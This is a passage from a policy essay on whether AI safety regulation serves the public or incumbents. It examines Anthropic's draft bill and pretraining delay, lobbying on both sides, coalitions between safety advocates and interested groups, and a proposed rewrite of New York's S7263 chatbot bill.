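All this is poor evidence for Sacks's accusation. A company that wanted to keep out rivals would have asked for strict licences and expensive audits. Under this draft, a newcomer could get a cheap audit as easily as Anthropic could, and a court would protect a rival's model from the government just as well as it would protect Claude. The draft looks more like what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. Anthropic's critics often make both accusations, even though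 the first implies that the draft's rules would be strict and the second that they would be weak.

| | Altman's licence | SB 53 | Anthropic's draft | No state or federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is burdened? | Developers of the most capable models | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers of the most capable models | Anyone whom a model harms |
| Who is exempt? | Developers below a threshold | Most startups | Developers of less capable models | All developers |
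| Can a newcomer qualify? | Only with the agency's approval | Yes, by publishing and reporting | Yes, by hiring an evaluator | It doesn't need to |
| Who can stop a release? | The agency | Mainly the company itself | A federal court | The company itself |
| How might incumbents gain? | Fewer rivals | Large rivals must match their practices | Little risk of a blocked model | Lower costs |

There is a good reason to involve a court, which is that an official who can ban a model overnight can also use that power to punish a company for its politics. Hashim thinks the draft is the work of a company that a capricious administration had targeted. But Congress could reduce this risk by letting the agency block a model for a couple of weeks while a court reviews the decision. Fear of arbitrary officials also doesn't explain why evaluators should need no licence.

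Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his fuller explanation. He said the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative text, and left out some things it would like to see in law, partly because they were too new. Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill are showing what they are asking for, and that Anthropic therefore seemed content with a weak compromise.

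Six weeks later the company's position had changed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that government agencies, or organisations they license, should test the most capable models. It also proposed that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. Critics had attacked the draft on almost exactly these points. The change counts in Anthropic's favour, but the essay isn't binding, so the next bill its lobbyists circulate will be better evidence.

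### A six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and its security against theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead of a competitor, it gave up half of its lead.

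This support puts Anthropic at a disadvantage and gives its rivals a chance to catch up without giving up anything themselves, which is the opposite of what protectionism would predict. But Anthropic may recover some of what it loses through recruitment, since Amodei himself writes that many employees joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He also said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, so the company hadn't held back a model that it had found to be dangerous.

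The public seems to gain very little from the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the later run can presumably use better methods and make up most of the lost time. Amodei's claim that the delay is expensive is compatible with this estimate, because six weeks can matter a great deal to a company in a close race even if they hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous model.

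A less conspicuous promise in the essay could have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland projects that keeping this up throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, though these are medians of very wide ranges.

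Anthropic accepts a disadvantage by waiting alone, and a compulsory wait would end it. DuPont similarly preferred limits on CFCs that also bound its foreign competitors. But a compulsory wait might still hurt the leader most, because the company with the most capable model loses the most when it can't use that model for research. A competitor whose models were too weak for the rule to cover could keep working, so an incumbent that wanted to protect its lead would probably ask for a different rule.

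### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about, and says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

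Some of the signers have money at stake. Igor Babuschkin runs River AI and co-founded xAI, both AI companies that compete with Anthropic. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can download. Mary Rasenberger leads the Authors Guild, whose members compete with AI for readers. Their signatures deserve the same skepticism as a bar association's support for a ban on chatbots. Peter Scholze, a mathematician, and Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer, are not experts on AI lobbying, but their signatures deserve more weight as signs of sincerity because neither has an obvious way to profit if Anthropic sells fewer shares.

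The statement doesn't name the self-serving regulation, which may be why it attracted so many different people. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate AI, presumably thinks Anthropic asks for too many rules. Holly Elmore and Maxime Fournes, who lead groups that want to pause AI development, presumably think Anthropic asks for too few. The leaked bill supports their complaint much better than Verdon's.

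In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Outsiders could have checked whether the company kept that promise. Without it, Anthropic's later six-week delay is harder to interpret.

### People who profit from having no rules

People who accuse AI companies of protectionism often have money at stake too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations when companies make them in their own interest. One of their examples is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. An expert told the researchers that many elected officials took the announcement as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

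In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million. It campaigns for a single national framework in place of separate state laws. The first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the most capable models. Anthropic also spends on elections, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

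The donations show that the leading AI companies disagree about safety rules. They also show how much each side wants to win, but they are weak evidence of which side is right. If the rules mainly protected incumbents, it would be odd for OpenAI's president to help pay for a campaign against them. As with the radio stations of 1927, this split makes it hard to treat the industry as having one plan.

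Industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count cited by Wei and colleagues. A congressional staffer told the researchers that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

The opponents' most persuasive argument is that a patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most. Suppose 20 states each require a different report that costs $200,000 a year to prepare. That $4 million is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 20 percent for a startup that takes in $20 million. This is a good argument for one national standard, or for exempting small companies from state laws, but not against SB 53, which already exempts them. Repealing SB 53 would mostly save money for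 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

The question of whether backers respond to evidence also applies to Andreessen Horowitz, which could say what kind of accident would persuade it that the most capable models need mandatory tests, just as a drivers' union could name an acceptable crash rate. The firm could also support a federal law that binds only the largest developers. The startups it funds would have no compliance costs under such a law and might gain on their bigger competitors, so if the firm opposed it, concern for startups would not explain why.

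## How safety advocates should handle coalitions with interested groups

Most of the groups that help pass AI safety rules have a stake in them. Actors, drivers, social workers and at least one leading AI company have backed restrictions that might benefit them. People who worry mainly about catastrophic risks have argued since at least 2022 about whether to accept such help and what to give in return.

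### The argument over allies

In December 2022 digital artists protested against AI-generated pictures on ArtStation, a website where they show their work, and a few were reportedly planning to hire a lobbyist. Some people who feared that AI could cause human extinction wanted to support the artists, because anything that slowed AI down would leave more time to make it safe.

Matthew Barnett argued against this in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022). AI improves through more computing power, more data and better algorithms, so if a law restricts only one of these, AI can still advance through the others. The artists wanted to restrict data for reasons unrelated to extinction, so their rules would slow the dangerous parts of AI development only by coincidence.

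Barnett also feared that a bad rule would be hard to replace with a better one and might even make alignment harder. If Congress allowed developers to train only on works in the public domain, models would learn mostly from people who wrote over 95 years ago, and researchers might lose data that would help them make AI behave well. He made an exception if very powerful AI was less than five years away, in which case helping friendly groups pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible".

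Several commenters thought Barnett had attacked a position nobody held. One said artists were asking for consent or payment, not a ban on training with copyrighted work. Another thought strict copyright might help alignment, because being able to sell good datasets would give people more reason to build them. A third worried that copyright would slow responsible Western developers without slowing less responsible ones elsewhere. Barnett replied that he wasn't asking anyone to shun artists, only not to back hasty rules just because they seemed "better than nothing".

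The most useful reply was that a rule that makes alignment research harder can still improve safety if it slows risky research even more. Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away and the safety research needed to control it will take 66. A copyright law adds 10 percent to the time until dangerous AI and 2 percent to the time the safety research takes. Dangerous AI then arrives after 66 months and the safety research takes about 67, so the law has cut the gap from six months to about one. But if the law adds 10 percent to both, the gap grows to 6.6 months.

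Other people concerned about AI risk wanted to do much more for artists. In 2023, one organiser proposed that safety funders pay for artists' lawsuits, arguing that artists and data workers were already restraining AI companies, while companies could water down any new safety law. A supporter compared the artists to villagers suing to stop a coal plant because it would spoil their view. Environmentalists would be foolish not to help, the supporter argued, even though the villagers would be content if the plant moved to another valley. Critics answered that nuisance lawsuits would alienate sympathetic people inside AI companies, and that a lost case can set a precedent.

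*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), by Anton Leicht, argues against broad popular campaigns. Leicht expects few people to march over loss-of-control scenarios, so a mass movement would have to attract people who worry about jobs, inequality or the environment, and those concerns could easily come to dominate it. He also argues that a movement needs a fixed demand, as the Brexit campaign had, but the right AI policy changes as the technology does. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but there is no such count for the risk of extinction. Leicht prefers separate groups with narrow issues, such as artists who campaign on copyright. He sees Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as an example to follow.

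Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues the opposite. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". Those constituencies care about children, jobs, surveillance and data centres. Leicht replies that if the movement takes on every concern about AI, whatever law passes will leave out extinction. But in a 2025 poll, extinction already ranked last among the public's worries about AI, so safety advocates may lose little by broadening the movement.

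Alliances that depend on an ambiguous word are also a worry. A drivers' union, a social workers' association and a researcher who fears extinction can all campaign for "AI safety". The union wants a human in the cab, the association wants a licensed therapist in the room, and the researcher wants limits on what companies may build. The alliance would probably split when it had to draft a bill. It would be especially fragile if the researcher wanted something drastic, such as an international halt to AI development, because allies with other goals would have no reason to accept the sacrifices it required.

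### What the disagreement depends on

Barnett's argument depends most on how much time is left. He wrote four years ago, so the five-year window in his exception is nearly over, and anyone who expects very powerful AI soon falls under the exception. But he also correctly predicted more chances to regulate AI for the right reasons. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most capable models without restricting anyone's training data.

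The licensing record supports Barnett's fear of lock-in, since states permanently repealed less than 5 percent of the occupational rules that Carollo and colleagues studied. The risk is greatest when a rule makes money for a group, because that group will organise to defend it. This is a reason for safety advocates to be more careful with allies who stand to profit than with other allies, even if both are equally sincere.

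Only some restrictions on AI slow the development of dangerous AI. A ban on chatbots that interpret eviction notices or offer therapy restricts how people use a model and takes some revenue from developers, but leaves them free to train a more capable one. Copyright lawsuits haven't slowed training much either. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was about a thousandth of the company's valuation a year later, and in the same case a judge ruled that training on books was fair use. So people who want to slow dangerous AI have little reason to support most of the restrictions that incumbents want. They would do better to support rules on developing the most capable models, though few incumbents outside the AI industry care about those rules.

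The dispute over credibility is harder to settle. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that AI safety groups tend to accumulate power by raising money, seeking influence in governments and placing like-minded people in jobs. They may have good reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell those reasons from self-interest. Safety groups have the same problem when they judge a bar association's motives. Safety groups' staff also earn a living from concern about AI, and self-serving bias presumably affects them too.

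Opponents have used safety groups' funding against them. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project had spent nearly $50,000 lobbying in Nebraska in under three months. Encode also gave $10,000 to the campaign of a Utah legislator who introduced a safety bill days later. The bills would have required AI companies to publish safety plans, and neither group sells anything that such a law would protect. But the Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors, which makes the accusation of a hidden agenda harder to answer. The newspaper attacked Encode too, even though Encode's founder had named its main funder in a 2023 interview.

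### SB 1047 and the actors

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, though the bill had little to do with its members' work. More than 100 people in the entertainment industry also signed a letter asking Governor Newsom to approve it. No clause in the bill protected actors' jobs, so the safety groups didn't have to accept a worse text in exchange for the union's support.

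Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost and could miss smaller, more specialised ones that were just as dangerous. Twelve days earlier he had signed two bills that the actors' union also wanted, which limit the use of digital replicas of living and dead performers. The safety groups, by contrast, got nothing until SB 53 passed a year later.

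The alliance wasn't necessarily a mistake. Newsom might have signed the replica bills and vetoed SB 1047 whatever position the union took on SB 1047. But famous supporters didn't make up for the opposition of much of the AI industry, and the union could support SB 1047 without risking its own bills.

### The moratorium of 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* (2025) describes the opposition that formed, which included the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, a populist ally of President Trump. According to *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also spoke out against the moratorium. These officials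 had their own interest in opposing it, because it would have taken power away from them.

Shortly before the Senate voted, the coalition nearly split. Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the moratorium, offered a compromise to Blackburn, whose state, Tennessee, has a large music industry. Axios' *Blackburn Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported that they agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five, with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn said she was "pleased". According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025), the changes included language to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law the country music industry had championed against copying artists' voices.

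According to Reason, the revised moratorium would have applied to states that took a share of $500 million in federal broadband money. Those states could still have enforced "generally applicable" laws on issues like fraud, child safety and likeness, as long as the laws didn't burden AI too heavily. A state law written specifically for the most capable models doesn't seem to fit any of those exceptions. So musicians and child-safety groups would have kept most of what they wanted, while a state that took the money would probably have had to give up laws like SB 53.

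Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed an amendment to remove the whole moratorium, which passed 99–1, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* (2025), from the Senate Commerce Committee. The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone realised only in the early hours of the morning that the moratorium didn't have enough votes. Cruz said that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn hadn't backed out, though he had an obvious reason to say so.

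Supporters of a broad movement and supporters of narrow groups can both cite this victory as support. The opponents were extremely diverse, but they shared no organisation or programme, and each campaigned for their own reasons. Leicht argues that senators listened because the anger was plainly genuine, and that they might have dismissed it if safety groups had been recruiting populists beforehand.

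### The coalitions of 2026

Opponents of federal limits on state AI laws have since become more organised. Congress dropped a similar ban from its annual defence bill in December 2025. In 2026, conservative groups including the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation launched the Alliance for a Better Future, which planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising (Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, 2026).

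In mid-2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft's rules for the most capable models include safety disclosures, reports of critical incidents, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). It would also restrict state AI laws for three years.

More than 100 organisations and a few state legislators signed Check My Ads' letter *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signers included the Writers Guild of America West, the National Association of Voice Actors, several large unions and the Alliance for Secure AI, which worries about both immediate and long-term risks. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation also signed, alongside unions that many of its conservative partners usually oppose.

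The signers objected mainly that the draft would let states regulate how companies deploy AI but not how they develop it. They argued that stopping a model from helping to build a bioweapon means training it differently. A company could therefore challenge almost any rule about a model's behavior as a rule about development. Even a weak challenge might deter an attorney general with a small budget.

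Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, also opposed the restriction on state laws, which he thought made the draft do more harm than good. But he called the rest the best federal framework yet proposed for the most capable models, and wanted Congress to fix the draft. The signers told Congress to reject it, though they named several parts worth passing separately.

The difference matters more to some signers than to others. The Writers Guild loses little if Congress never requires incident reports from AI developers, but the Alliance for Secure AI badly wants that requirement and could lose it. In late November, tech companies were still lobbying for a single national rulebook while Congress considered a federal minimum standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

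Child-safety groups have done best so far. They won new laws in New York and California in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press reported that New York's attorney general can ask for a chatbot to be shut down and its data destroyed. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer laws.

| Episode | What interested or single-issue allies got | What people worried about catastrophe got |
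|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Actors got two laws on digital replicas | A veto, then the weaker SB 53 a year later |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Musicians and child-safety groups kept their state laws | States stayed free to regulate the most capable models |
| The compromise that failed, 2025 | Exceptions for likeness and children | Probably nothing |
| Great American AI Act, 2026 | State laws survive while the draft stalls | State laws survive, but with no federal framework yet |

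These coalitions have been much better at blocking bills than at passing them. Groups that oppose a bill need to agree only that it should fail, so it hardly matters if they mean different things by "safety". When they want to pass one, they have to agree on a text, and each group then has a reason to trade away the parts it doesn't need.

### Terms of cooperation

Safety groups can work with almost anyone if they endorse specific texts instead of organisations. The exact version matters, because a group that simply endorsed New York's "chatbot bill" would by now have put its name to three different rules. The original text of S7263 restricted advice, while the amended text bans only impersonation. In August 2026 State Senator Gonzalez introduced another version, S10675, which adds teachers to the professions a chatbot may not impersonate. One of its new clauses relies on a law against paying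 unqualified teachers with school money, which is an odd fit because chatbots are not paid a salary.

A safety group should also publish its reasons and its funding, including any stakes its donors have in AI companies. This doesn't prevent attacks, as Encode found. But a group that wants legislators to discount the bar's testimony because of lawyers' incomes would be inconsistent if it kept its own donors secret. Publishing its reasons would also make an ambiguous alliance less misleading, because legislators could see that a union and a safety group support the same clause for different purposes.

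When a group supports a bill with bad clauses, it should say which clauses are bad. The New York State Bar Association's committee did this with S7263, supporting the bill while asking for changes to three provisions. A safety group that stays silent about a bad clause to keep its allies happy will struggle to ask for its repeal later.

The bill should set a performance standard, give safe products a way to qualify, and leave enforcement to people who don't compete with those products. These requirements follow from the features that separate protection from rent extraction. An expiry date limits lock-in because the beneficiaries then have to persuade a majority to renew the rule, not just block its repeal.

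Expiry dates are riskier for rules on the most capable models. Barnett mentions an "overhang", in which developers make a sudden leap when a restriction ends because computing power or algorithms have improved in the meantime. One of his commenters argued that if a safe system takes more computing power or data than a dangerous one, lifting limits gradually would create a period when developers could build only the dangerous kind. For these models, a compulsory review at a fixed date would be better than automatic expiry.

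The last term is an agreement, made beforehand, on what would end the group's support. Blackburn accepted Cruz's compromise because it protected the people she was most concerned about, and nothing suggests she had promised anyone to refuse it. If the members of that coalition had agreed in advance not to accept exceptions only for their own laws, Cruz would have had less to offer. Members could still break such a promise, but doing so would be embarrassing if they had made it publicly.

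A group should hold itself to the same rule. It could say it will withdraw if an amendment removes the test that lets AI qualify, or if the bill still excludes chatbots after they beat newly qualified lawyers on the same questions.

### S7263 rewritten

A version of S7263 that followed these terms might keep the amended bill's ban on impersonation and add a limit on errors for questions with checkable answers.

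| Clause | Amended bill | Rewritten bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Law, medicine, engineering and other licensed professions | The same for impersonation, but the error limit covers only a published list of questions, such as court deadlines |
| Impersonation | Operators may not "knowingly permit" it | They must also stop it within seven days of a credible complaint |
| Wrong advice | No rule | The state tests popular chatbots, and an operator over the error limit must fix the fault or stop answering those questions |
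| Route to qualify | None | A chatbot under the limit is exempt from unauthorized-practice law for those questions |
| Disclaimers | No defence | No defence for a chatbot that claims a licence |
| Notice that users are talking to AI | As large as the largest text on the website | Easy to read |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus users hurt by a fault the operator knew about and didn't fix |
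| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | Depends on how many users the chatbot misled |
| Expiry | None | The error limit ends after three years unless legislators renew it |

The eviction example suggests where to set the error limit. Losing the chatbot costs tenants an average of $56 per answer, and each mistake costs them $10,000, so taking it away helps tenants only if the chatbot gets more than 0.56 percent of answers wrong, or about one in 180. If lawyers also make mistakes, the limit should be looser. The state could ask a sample of newly qualified lawyers the same questions and publish their results alongside the chatbot's.

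Popular chatbots would have to take the test, but they could keep answering legal questions unless they failed it. This avoids one of the original bill's worst effects, which was to give operators a reason to refuse all legal questions. The state would pay for the tests, so a small charity could have its chatbot tested as easily as OpenAI could. The state would also repeat the tests after major updates and changes in the law.

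The exemption fills a gap in the amended bill, which neither bans advice nor protects it. An operator whose chatbot never claims a licence could still face a suit for unauthorized practice under the older rules, as Nippon Life's case against OpenAI shows. Under the rewritten bill, an operator that passed the test would be protected from such suits when its chatbot answered the listed questions.

The bar committee suggested the change to the notice. The amended bill, like the original, requires the notice to be as large as the biggest text on the website, which the committee said was impracticable and might conflict with accessibility standards. Lawyers gain nothing from smaller notices, and the suggestion is good even though it comes from an interested ally.

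The daily penalty in the amended bill could reach about $5.5 million over a year. That would force a legal aid charity to close but would hardly affect a company with $20 billion in revenue. Basing the penalty on the number of users misled would make it highest where the harm was greatest.

Only the error limit needs to expire, because a limit that makes sense for the chatbots of 2026 may be far too loose in three years. The list of questions will need changing by then too. The ban on impersonation can stay, since a false licence number will still be false in 2029.

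Some allies would probably leave the coalition. The bar committee wanted a narrower bill and would get one, but it might not accept an exemption that lets accurate chatbots compete with lawyers. If it did, its support would be much better evidence for the bill than its January memo was. Therapists' associations would keep the ban on impersonation but not get a ban on AI therapy, because therapy has no answer key and wouldn't be on the list.

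The Business Council, which opposed the original bill, would get most of what it asked for on impersonation and disclaimers, as well as an exemption it hadn't requested. It might still oppose the bill over the users' right to sue, which the tech industry usually fights. People who had supported S7263 only because it would hurt AI companies would have no reason to support the rewritten bill, which would help companies with accurate products.

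Tenants' groups and consumer advocates would have good reasons to support it. People concerned mainly about extinction would have little reason to work on any version of the bill, because a chatbot that misreads a court deadline doesn't threaten humanity. They could leave it alone without offending anyone.

### Whether strict terms make a coalition too weak

Many organisers would object that a bill like this has lost most of its supporters before the first vote. Legislators respond to groups that can deliver money and votes, and the rewritten bill offers the lawyers and therapists very little. Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists also predicts that rules pass more easily when somebody profits from them. McCoy warned that Congress will write AI laws with whoever takes part, so safety groups that insist on perfect bills may have no influence over the laws that pass.

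Offering incumbents generous terms can help a coalition, but recent history doesn't show that it reliably wins. Professional associations sponsored California's ban on AI therapy, and legislators passed it almost unanimously, but Newsom vetoed it. The original S7263 offered professionals far more than the amended version, and it didn't become law either. The coalition against the moratorium won without giving any profession a favourable new rule. These few cases can't show which kind of coalition usually wins, but they suggest that a veto or a determined opponent can matter as much as the number of allies.

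The terms also lose fewer votes than they may seem to. A union can still endorse a text that safety advocates endorse, and disclosing donors or naming a bad clause doesn't require anyone to leave. Allies leave mainly over the demands for a route to qualify and an expiry date, which reduce what incumbents can earn.

Whether those demands are worth the lost votes depends on how much harm the allies' clauses would do. Suppose a bill written on strict terms would be worth $100 million a year to the public and has a 20 percent chance of passing. Dropping those terms would bring in allies who raise its chances to 40 percent, but their clauses would cut its value to $40 million a year. The strict version then has an expected value of $20 million a year, and the loose version $16 million. If the clauses cut the bill's value only to $70 million, the loose version's expected value rises to $28 million,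 and a safety group should probably accept it while still saying which clauses it opposes.

But if the clauses make the bill do more harm than good, improving its odds of passing makes things worse. That could easily happen if a ban shuts out a chatbot that is more accurate than the help most tenants can get.

Safety advocates can reasonably trade away an expiry date when the risk is severe and the rule is otherwise good, because legislators can still repair a rule without one, though it will be harder. A way for AI products to qualify is much more valuable. Without it, a rule can keep excluding products that have become safer than the people it protects from competition, and those people will have a strong incentive to keep it that way.
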